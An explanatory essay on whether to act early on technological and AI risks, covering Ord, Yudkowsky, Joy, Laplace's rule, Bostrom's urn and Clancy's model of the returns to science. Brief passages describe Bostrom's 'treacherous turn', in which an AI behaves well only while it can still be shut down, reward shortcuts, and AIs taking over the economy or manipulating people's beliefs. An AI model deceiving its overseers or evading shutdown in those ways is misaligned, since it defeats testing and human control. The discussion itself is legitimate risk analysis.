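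Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), *Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. That was a fair judgment of the computers of 1981, which had done much more good than harm. But few learned from experience and none controlled anything like Wiener's missiles, so their record could not show whether machines that did these things would be safe.

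In the earlier paper, from 1952, Wiener wrote that the danger lay in machines giving material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still true. It is also close to what Wiener argued in 1960, since a badly designed war game is a human mistake that a machine carries out very quickly. Samuel was right, though, that Wiener had expected automatic factories too soon and had doubted that computers would take over the work of translators and filing clerks. Wiener predicted poorly what machines would do and when, but he identified two dangers that did not depend on those predictions. Describing them in 1960 did not solve them, as the boat race showed 56 years later.

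### Work that takes time

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked which kinds of work people should do early. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become. Ord accepted much of Hanson's case for waiting. A researcher who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that she chose the wrong danger or the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific technical research done then would be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

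But he thought other work gained from an early start. If a group of researchers is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort. Skills and well-run organisations also pay off for longer if people acquire them early. Most importantly, people can recruit others, who recruit others in turn. Ord suggested that one early hour of this could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Whether it does depends on how fast the group grows. Over 25 years, growth of 10 or 20 per cent a year would give

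1.10²⁵ ≈ 11 hours or 1.20²⁵ ≈ 95 hours

for each hour spent at the start. Growth slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to persuade, so the hundredfold figure is optimistic. Ord also warned that growing too quickly could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

His last reason for starting early, and the one he trusted least, was that some research has to proceed in sequence, which he called serial depth. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he was unsure how to weigh them against the risk of working on the wrong problem. His paper therefore supports early debate, training and planning much better than it supports early technical work. He still wanted some technical research early, to find out whether the danger from AI was credible and to persuade other academics to take it seriously.

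Some problems, such as McCarthy's reward button, don't depend on the details of a design. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. Any system that learns from reward could take a similar shortcut, so researchers can study the problem in simple programs. This only partly answers Hanson's claim that control requires detail, because a remedy that works in a simple program may fail in a more capable one.

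In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, but that people can plan without knowing. Suppose that its arrival is equally likely in each of the next forty years, and that some necessary preparation takes ten. If people start now, they have a 75 per cent chance of finishing in time. If they start in ten years, they have a 50 per cent chance. They can therefore see that waiting reduces their chance of being ready by a third, even without knowing the date. The reduction would be smaller if they could count on learning the date well in advance.

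### Waiting for a signal

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, denied that anyone could count on that. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is his term for AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's.) He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke gradually filled a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported it 75 per cent of the time. If three students in a room had acted as independently as that, at least one of them would have reported the smoke in

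1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 per cent

of groups. Only three groups out of eight did. A student who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it just 10 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people looking calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected that there would never be such an alarm for AI, because experts could always dispute what an advance meant. Anyone who waited for them to agree would wait until it was too late.

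Yudkowsky added examples of experts who failed to see an advance coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later. These cases show that an expert's doubts are weak evidence that an advance is far off, but not that it is usually close, because Yudkowsky picked advances that happened. Researchers in nuclear fusion have often expected success too soon.

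Yudkowsky's evidence about AI forecasts is more direct. In a 2017 survey, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do everything that people do. The forecast was a 50% chance within 44 years when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply, but within 121 years when it was about automating every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should have been similar. He also describes asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. If experts can't confidently say what AI won't do within two years, there is little reason to trust their confidence about the next several decades.

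People could respond by designing an alarm in the form of a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a specified action if tests show that an AI has a specified ability, such as deceiving its operators. This would weaken Yudkowsky's claim that no signal can bring agreement. But people would have to agree on the test, the threshold and the response beforehand, so even those who want to wait for a signal have reason to debate now what it should be.

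A commitment of this kind depends on a reliable test. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn," in which an AI behaves well only while people can still switch it off. If that happened, tests on early systems would give people false reassurance. Researchers would have to anticipate the problem to design a test for it.

Yudkowsky's last argument is that postponing work can become a habit. While raising money for his research institute, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He advised anyone who meant to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising and publishing their best current plan. This is a way to find out whether there is really nothing to do yet, and Hanson's small group of people who watch for the right time could easily adopt it.

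### Interests that form around a technology

Even if everyone recognised the signal, they might not be free to act on it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, illustrates this with the atomic bomb in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). In his account, American scientists began the work because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some physicists thought they should stop, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, argued for continuing. Joy thinks the most likely reason they went on was momentum, since the first test was nearly ready.

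The example is weaker than he suggests, because the United States was still at war with Japan. But he gave a plausible reason for expecting commercial technologies to be harder to stop than military ones. Companies earn money from them and compete to develop them, while nobody profits from publicising the dangers. Workers and customers also come to depend on a technology as it spreads, which is part of Collingridge's power problem.

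This can happen even when no one is defending a harmful product, as it did with email. In 1982, engineers set a standard for sending email that included no way to check that a message came from the address it gave. Few people used email then, and most of them trusted each other. By the time fraud was common, millions of separately run computers relied on the standard, and adding checks took decades. Discussing forgery in 1982 could have led to a better design with very little effort.

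Early debate can keep vested interests from becoming entrenched only if somebody turns it into a design, a standard or a law. Some interests are always present. The researchers at Serbelloni already had grants to protect in 1972, when hardly anyone's living depended on AI. People who act early also still face Collingridge's information problem, because they may not know which restraint to choose.

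### Urgency without a sudden jump

In 2019 Hanson wrote that the main reason for concern about AI still seemed to be that a single system might suddenly outgrow all others and take over. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, disagreed, and in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) listed four dangers that could arise even if many AIs became powerful together.

1. People's property rights may not hold up if AIs are far more capable than their owners.
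2. Making an AI share human values is likely to be costly. If the first human-level AIs don't share them, safer ones may never catch up.
3. AIs may gradually take over the economy. What is slow for them could be fast for people, who might be left with a very small share before they solved the problem.
4. Very intelligent AIs may become so persuasive that people can't protect their own beliefs and values without an equally capable AI on their side.

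"Disjunctive" means that any one of these would be enough. If each had a 20 per cent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 per cent.

But Dai's four reasons are not independent, because they all assume that AIs will become much more capable than people and that making them share human values will be difficult. If the chance that both assumptions hold is 30 per cent, the chance that at least one reason is right can't exceed 30 per cent, however many similar reasons Dai adds. The four reasons don't assume sudden progress, however, which matters because Hanson's argument for waiting depends heavily on progress being smooth.

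Hanson replied in the comments that what matters is how much warning people get and how quickly they can move resources to the problem. He saw no sign that human-level AI was close. Dai quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance that machines would make human labour obsolete at 15 per cent within ten years and 35 per cent within twenty. Hanson called those numbers "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. He added that people in most fields ask for more money for their own work, so outsiders shouldn't simply believe them. This is a fair warning about motives, though Dai answered that he was not paid for his work on the subject and that Christiano was spending his own money on it.

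Dai's best reply was that funders can invest money and have more to spend later, but researchers can't save up their working time. He also thought that making AI safe might require solving philosophical problems that could take a century. These problems may be as old as Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with that reasoning, and a machine that weighs rewards by their probability could be open to the same argument. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected people to make more progress once they could work on real systems. Neither can easily prove the other wrong in advance, but if the problems do take a century, as Dai thought they might, even a clear ten-year warning would be far too short.

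### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum's argument for limiting the use of computers does not depend on a forecast of what they will be able to do. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he accepted that nobody could set a limit on how intelligent computers might become. But he thought their intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer's experience must differ from a person's. He concluded that people should not give computers certain tasks, however well computers performed them.

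McCarthy published a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in 1976. He argued that if nobody should do a task, computers shouldn't do it either, but he saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. He attributed the book's position to "new left" politics. He also objected to its moral language. Weizenbaum had written that people with a firm sense of their own identity can tell how to act without asking anyone. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought applying such a principle to a particular case would take a priesthood.

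Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that he meant the opposite, since he didn't believe people needed experts to guide them on moral questions. On therapy, he noted that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders but harms the patient. He feared that patients who received therapy from a machine would come to see themselves as objects, as he thought some surgeons did after years of treating bodies as things to cut and sew.

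McCarthy was right that a moral rule has to be clear enough to apply, and Weizenbaum's rules were often vague. But the lobotomy example is a good answer to the claim that a cure is all that matters. It also shows that Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapy depends on a forecast of how patients would feel, rather than of what computers will be able to do. If patients tried it and felt no more like objects than readers of self-help books do, the objection would be much weaker.

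His principle is stronger when applied to judges. Someone could hold that a defendant is entitled to a decision from a person who understands what prison would mean, even if a machine made fewer mistakes. No experiment with a working system would refute that view, so it can't be too early to discuss it. The discussion isn't urgent, though, until somebody plans to build such a judge.

Weizenbaum also predicted that if computers could recognise speech, governments would use them to eavesdrop. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the US National Security Agency was already sorting intercepted cables by computer. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the agency turning phone calls into searchable text. Weizenbaum could foresee this decades ahead because he extrapolated from what the agency was already doing.

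### Joy's call for relinquishment

Joy went further than anyone else here by asking people to give up whole lines of research. He worried that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might copy themselves and spread, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building nuclear weapons also requires rare materials and large facilities, but he expected these technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals.

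The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose that a million people were able to release something catastrophic, and that each had only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Joy doubted that defences would save people in time. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed releasing protective machines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy replied that such a system might attack what it was supposed to protect. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. If he was right, waiting until a concrete system existed would be useless, because the first one to escape might do irreversible harm.

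The main objection to relinquishment is that nobody could enforce it. Joy admitted much of the difficulty. The same laboratory methods have commercial and military uses, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, and people would resist the loss of privacy. He still thought the problem solvable, and cited biological weapons as an encouraging precedent. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969, partly because other countries and terrorists could have copied them easily, and an international treaty followed in 1972. But that treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which shows that relinquishment can leave a dangerous technology with whoever is most willing to cheat.

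It would also sacrifice benefits. Joy thought that golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing. In 2023, regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. A ban broad enough to stop every engineered plague might have stopped both. Someone writing a narrower ban in 2000 would have needed to know which research would lead to which result, and some of Joy's own forecasts were wrong. He thought a breakthrough that would make self-replicating nanomachines possible was quite likely within twenty years, but it didn't happen.

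Joy would accept heavy losses because he thought the alternative might be extinction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. If that figure is roughly right, and relinquishment would remove much of the risk, giving up some privacy and medicines is reasonable. But the figure is one philosopher's judgment, and relinquishment would remove less of the risk if people cheated. Joy's proposal is more convincing for narrow fields, such as experiments that make lethal viruses more contagious, where the benefits are disputed and few laboratories have the skill and equipment to do the work.

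## Does a good record say anything about the next technology?

Bill Joy expected this century's technologies to be dangerous in ways that earlier ones were not. John McCarthy expected progress to stay good, largely because it had been good so far. They disagreed partly about how much anyone can learn about the next technology from the previous ones. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such problems.

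### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose that an event has happened s times in n trials, and that before the first trial every probability from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely. The chance that it will happen in the next trial is then

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Imagine that historians agreed on a list of 100 major technologies and judged that 90 of them had done more good than harm. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record, would give the next one a 91/102, or 89 per cent, chance of doing more good than harm. None of the 100 has caused human extinction, so by the same rule the chance that the next one will is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Someone could therefore be right both to expect the next technology to be good and to find its dangers unacceptable.

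The risk also accumulates. The chance of surviving the next 100 technologies is

101/102 × 102/103 × … × 200/201 = 101/201 ≈ 50 per cent,

because each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. Each survival is a little more evidence of safety, so the risk falls from 1/102 for the next technology to 1/201 for the hundredth. (If it stayed at 1/102, the chance of surviving all 100 would be only 37 per cent.) A longer list doesn't help much. After 1,000 technologies without an extinction, the next one would carry a risk of about 0.1 per cent, but the chance of surviving another 1,000 would again be about half.

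These results depend on assumptions that are easy to challenge. Laplace's assumption that every probability is equally likely at the start gives the very first technology a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction, which hardly anyone would believe about a stone axe. Suppose instead that someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that no technology can cause extinction, and uses Laplace's assumption only for the other 50 per cent. After 100 harmless technologies, their estimate of the risk from the next one is (1/102)², or about 1 in 10,400. That is about a hundred times smaller than the estimate Laplace's assumption alone gives from the same record.

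The result also depends on what one counts. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and if each year is a trial, the rule gives a risk of about 0.05 per cent for the next century. If each technology is a trial and the century brings another 100 of them, the risk is 50 per cent. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) counts people instead. It treats anyone alive today as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, of whom there have been about 100 billion so far, and estimates the risk at about 0.2 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over a century. Nobody can tell from the record alone which unit is right.

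The most doubtful assumption is that every trial carries the same risk. Ploughs and printing presses could not have killed everyone however badly people used them, so their record is no evidence about technologies that could. If only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens belong on the list, n is 2 and the rule gives a risk of 1/4 for the next such technology. That estimate comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption of a 50 per cent risk.

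### Nobody records an extinction

People can only discuss their record if they have survived. Suppose each of 100 technologies carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction. About one civilisation in 38,000 would survive them all, and its historians would see the same unbroken record as historians in a world where technology was harmless. On this argument, people cannot infer from their survival so far how much danger they were in.

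John Leslie, whose estimate of extinction risk Joy cited, answered with a well-known example. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence that they missed on purpose, because he was far more likely to survive if they did. In the same way, people were more likely to survive a hundred technologies if the technologies were fairly safe, so their survival is some evidence of safety. Philosophers still dispute how far this reasoning extends to cases where the observers would otherwise never have existed.

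Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much the selection effect could matter for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10 per cent, so that upper limit is less certain. If the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same 10 per cent chance gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

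They then supposed that humans had to develop something further, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, while science took a million years on average, nearly every species would die out before acquiring science. The few that did acquire it would have done so unusually early, and would have only about 1,000 years of history behind them. Humans have a far longer history, so they can still rule out a risk that high. In the simplest version of this model, correcting for the selection effect never doubles the upper limits.

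The correction could be much larger if science always took about 200,000 years to develop. Every species able to ask the question would then have a history about that long, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues find this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa seem to have made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these were widespread in Europe. They also checked their limits against other species, whose fossils would exist whether or not humans had survived. *Homo erectus*, for example, lasted more than 1.7 million years.

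A similar calculation is much less reassuring for nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving this long would be about 1 in 5,000. At 1 per cent a year, it would be 44 per cent. Survival since 1945 is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 per cent, which would still probably end humanity within a century.

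### Natural and man-made risks

The limit of 1 in 870,000 a year amounts to about 1 in 8,700 a century. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics alone have as much as a 1 in 30 chance of causing extinction in the coming century, nearly 300 times that limit. But it notes that other specialists call extinction from a biological weapon extremely unlikely. It also cites a survey of 2,778 researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI leading to extinction or something equally bad.

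Unlike the natural limits, which come from fossils, estimates of these man-made risks rest on judgment. But we can make a rough check without trusting anyone's view of future technology. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in that single year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious natural limit, though both Kennedy's odds and the one in a thousand are guesses.

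The comparison also limits what technology can have done for the survival of humanity, as opposed to the survival of individuals. If natural risks amount to at most 1 in 8,700 a century, then even a technology that removed all of them could not offset a man-made risk larger than that. Some technology does help. Astronomers have identified the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and put the chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century at only 1 in 120,000. But the benefit is small because the danger was small already. (Over billions of years the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, and only technology could save anyone from that.)

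The researcher Seth Baum has warned that the limits on natural risk may no longer hold, because early humans did not depend on power grids and worldwide trade. A volcanic eruption that foragers survived might do more damage to people who buy their food. He is right that modern life could make a natural disaster worse, but most of the extra danger would then come from how people live now, so this is another reason to pay attention to man-made risks.

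### Bostrom's urn

In a 2019 paper on what he called the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His threshold for destruction is short of extinction. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on the paper, gives it as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. People have drawn many balls and no black one so far, but they can't undo an invention once they have made it.

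Bostrom argued that people had avoided a black ball mostly by luck. Nuclear bombs turned out to need the rare materials that Joy mentioned, but nobody had reason to be sure of that before physicists understood fission. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a bomb from some glass, some metal and a source of electricity. Cities could hardly have lasted in such a world. His hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a technology like this, and that civilisation will then survive only if governments can prevent nearly everyone from misusing it. He claimed only that nobody could be confident the hypothesis was false.

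The urn is misleading in one respect, because a ball has the same colour whenever someone draws it. The physicist Michael Nielsen's concept of a "recipe for ruin" avoids this problem. He uses the term for a simple, cheap method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) points out that whether a method is a recipe for ruin depends on what else people have. A virus that would devastate one population may hardly affect an immune one, and missiles are less dangerous if a missile shield comes first. If so, people can sometimes make an invention safer by changing the order in which they develop things. He thinks there may also be recipes that no defence could stop, and that people will probably find some if research continues as it does now.

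Choosing the order requires telling useful research from harmful research in advance, which John von Neumann thought impossible. In his 1955 essay he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was that people who had tried to keep military science secret from other scientists had succeeded for perhaps five years at most. Preventing all the harm would therefore mean stopping all technological progress, which he considered contrary to the spirit of the industrial age.

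The economist Matt Clancy gave a more recent example in an interview with the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. Video games created a market for chips that do many calculations at once, and the internet accumulated a huge amount of text. Neither looked like a step towards anything dangerous, but large language models needed both. Someone trying to slow down AI in 1995 by choosing which research to fund probably wouldn't have tried to hold back either.

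This is good evidence that people can't sort basic research by its distant consequences. It is weaker evidence that they can't judge finished products, such as leaded petrol, or near-term decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment that makes a virus more contagious. Even von Neumann's five years could matter if researchers used them to develop a vaccine.

Von Neumann concluded that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them "after varying amounts of trouble". But he had also argued that earlier societies could absorb the effects of new technology by spreading over a larger area, and that this was no longer possible once those effects covered the whole Earth. If he was right, the earlier tests were easier in the respect that worried him, because societies still had room to expand.

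### Weighing science against its dangers

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which he drafted in 2023 and revised in 2024, Clancy went further and tried to calculate whether faster science is still worth having. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, on a programme to make science more productive, and was at first frustrated that anyone doubted this was good. He worried that biology would soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. If so, a grant that speeds up science might bring forward engineered pandemics as well as new medicines.

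He did not model the dangers of AI, because companies drive most progress in AI and his grants would mainly affect academic research. AI matters in his model because it could make biological weapons easier to build, or transform the world so completely that past trends no longer apply.

He starts with a simple example. A parent can delay science by one year, and with it the start of the "time of perils", when engineered pandemics add a risk d to everyone's yearly chance of dying. Without the delay, the child spends one extra year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefits of science take decades to spread around the world, so only the grandchild receives them. Clancy estimates that a year of science improves the grandchild's life by 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.261 per cent through better health. The costs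 and benefits are equal when

2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d ≈ 0.19% a year.

His full model covers the whole population, assumes that research takes 74 years to benefit the average person, and includes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes beyond recognition. In this model, faster science does more good than harm unless it raises the annual death rate by more than 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points, depending on how he models health. In a population of eight billion, the higher figure is about 12 million extra deaths a year, somewhat more than COVID-19 caused in 2021.

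Clancy also compares the good done by spending a dollar on research with the good done by giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If research added no danger, it would do about 70 times as much good. A simpler version of his model gives 331 times, mainly because it assumes that a small change in death rates permanently changes population growth. He prefers the version in which health gains gradually slow down, and settles on about 60 times.

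The estimates of benefits are uncertain too. Clancy credits science with 56 per cent of the recent gains in life expectancy, although nobody has cleanly separated the effects of medicine from those of income and good government. But his result would hold even if science did only half as much good as he thinks, because the break-even level would still be about 0.07 per cent, which is higher than either of the forecasts he uses for the danger.

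### The forecasts behind the model

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people who had done well in earlier contests to predict events over months or a few years. The others were specialists in subjects such as AI and biosecurity. Participants made forecasts, argued about them online and then revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2100, and the median biosecurity specialist gave about 10 per cent.

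Clancy had to convert these answers into yearly risks of death and extinction, so the resulting numbers are his interpretation of the forecasts. He used a follow-up survey about how many people such a pandemic might kill, and assumed that nobody could engineer a virus capable of exterminating humanity until the time of perils begins, around 2038.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
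| Added risk of death each year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Risk of extinction each year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 times the benchmark | 48 times the benchmark |
| How much the future must be worth for faster science to do net harm | 19,000 to 91,000 years of present welfare | 95 to 472 years of present welfare |

Both groups' forecasts of ordinary deaths are well below the break-even level, so if extinction were impossible, both could support faster science despite disagreeing. Their implied risks of extinction differ by a factor of about 140. The superforecasters' figure is close to the natural limit of 1 in 870,000, while the experts' is about 200 times that limit.

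The last row of the table follows from a simple trade. On the experts' figures, a year of science is worth about eight days of the world's present welfare, but brings a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing everything that would have come afterwards. The two are equal if the future is worth

4,375 × 8/365 ≈ 96 years

of present welfare. (Clancy's exact figure is 95.) Many people would say that the future is worth far more than a century of the present. Someone who discounts future welfare by 1.4 per cent a year would put it at about the break-even level, assuming that incomes keep growing slowly. At 1.1 per cent, the lowest rate in the American government's 2023 guidance, the future is worth about 130 years and faster science does net harm.

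The experts' figures come from only 14 people, and people who expect catastrophe may be more likely to study it. But those who study engineered pathogens may also know of dangers that others have missed. Whether speeding up science is good or bad depends on who is right, and we can't yet tell that from any record.

### Clancy's verdict

Clancy thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One reason is that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 per cent. The best predictors may have understood the arguments on both sides, but it is also easier to predict what most people think if you agree with them.

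He also found that people who were pessimistic about one danger tended to be pessimistic about unrelated ones. The third of participants who worried most about AI were 14 times as pessimistic about natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, as the third who worried least about AI. This suggests that temperament affects the forecasts, but it doesn't show which temperament is more accurate. Finally, he cites specialists' prediction of between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks by certain groups from 2013 to 2022, when apparently only one happened. A single attack fits the low end of their range, but small attacks are poor evidence about a pandemic that could kill everyone.

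Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50 per cent chance that the necessary discoveries are already in print, so that slowing science would come too late. And he sees a 50 per cent chance that faster science would bring defences sooner and reduce the danger. The chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction is therefore

25% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%.

He concludes that faster science is very probably good, and that funders should mostly treat speeding up science and reducing its risks as separate goals.

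The 6.25 per cent is sensitive to his guesses. If the experts had an even chance of being right and the other two probabilities were 70 per cent instead of 50, the result would be nearly 25 per cent. Multiplying the three also assumes that they are independent. If the experts are right because AI will soon let amateurs use research that anyone can already read, it is more likely to be too late, and the figure would be lower than 6.25 per cent.

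A more serious problem is that even a small probability of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in a decision. The physicist Adrian Kent showed this for a particle collider in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). Other physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth over ten years was at most about 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, that allowed for an expected loss of up to 120 lives.

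The same can be done with Clancy's numbers. If faster science does harm only in the 1 in 16 case, and the danger there is as great as the experts think, an extra year of science raises the chance of extinction by about 1 in 70,000. In return, the world gets benefits worth about ten days of present welfare. Science then does net harm in expectation if the future is worth more than

70,000 × 10/365 ≈ 1,900 years

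of present welfare. Someone who expects civilisation to last another 5,000 years, and cares equally about everyone in it, would have to oppose faster science even though it is probably harmless.

Clancy's own figures contain an answer to this. He gives another 1 in 16 chance to the case where the experts are right, it isn't too late, and faster science leads to safety sooner. If science prevents as much extinction risk in that case as it creates in the harmful one, the two cancel out and only the ordinary benefits remain. Nobody knows whether the risk prevented equals the risk created. Clancy acknowledges that the harmful cases could dominate, but he declines to do the calculation because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond historical experience. That worry is reasonable, but it also applies to his reassuring numbers.

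### Growth and safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that a society should make itself safer as it gets richer. Extra spending adds less and less to the wellbeing of people who already have plenty, while staying alive becomes more valuable as life gets better. A rich society should therefore move inventors from consumer goods to medicine and safety, and accept slower growth as a result. Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and spending, as Jones's model predicts.

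In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for rapid growth from AI. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. In Clancy's model, wellbeing is 2 + ln(income), with today's income set to 1. A hundredfold rise in income would raise wellbeing from 2 to 6.6, enough to justify a 70 per cent chance of death (1 − 2/6.6). If wellbeing is instead 3 − 1/income, it also starts at 2 but can never exceed 3, so no increase in income could justify a risk of more than one in three. Jones added that if AI also saved lives by curing diseases, even people who cared little for extra income might accept a substantial risk.

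His calculation concerns the interests of people who are alive to benefit, so it gives little weight to people who might have been born later. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) identifies another reason why people may do too little to prevent extinction. When one person dies, their children can still enjoy what they saved, but after an extinction nobody is left to benefit. People who think extinction is likely therefore have a reason to spend now instead of investing in the future, including in ways to prevent extinction.

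Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 paper he later revised with Philip Trammell, that faster growth can make extinction less likely even if technology is dangerous. If people will pay for enough safety only once they are rich, faster growth shortens the dangerous period. For example, if that period lasted 50 years, with a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year, the total risk would be 9.5 per cent. If it lasted 25 years at the same annual risk, the total would be 4.9 per cent.

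That works if the danger comes from having the technology, as with a stockpile of missiles that someone could launch any day. If the danger comes from each new discovery, going twice as fast doubles the number of dangerous discoveries a year. The yearly risk would double to 0.4 per cent and the total would stay at 9.5 per cent. If haste also made people careless, and the yearly risk tripled to 0.6 per cent instead, the total would rise to 14 per cent.

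Some evidence suggests that societies respond to danger. About 5 per cent of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned COVID-19, and both groups in the forecasting tournament expected the yearly risk of engineered pandemics to fall after 2050. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500. But those cuts came from treaties and the end of the Cold War more than from rising incomes, and key treaties have since lapsed. Growth gives people the means to protect themselves, but using those means also requires time and willing governments.

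### Whether "technology" is too broad a class

All these arguments rely on a single record for technology, or science, as a whole. But hair clips, insulin and nerve gas have little in common except that people made them. Someone who judges a new weapon by the average of all inventions will be too optimistic, just as they would be too pessimistic if they judged a new vaccine by the record of weapons. The broader the class, the fewer features its members share that could affect how dangerous the next one is.

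People can also draw opposite conclusions from broad classes of technology. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap*, an essay from March 2026, generalises from all powerful technologies to a much gloomier forecast than McCarthy's. It argues that innovation is relentless, inventions always spread, every powerful technology can do harm, and nobody can recall one after its release. Its example of spread is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union copied within four years. Yet only nine countries have the bomb more than eighty years after the first test, and motorists can no longer buy leaded petrol anywhere. The essay's claims are true of many technologies, but the exceptions to them matter as much as the exceptions to McCarthy's.

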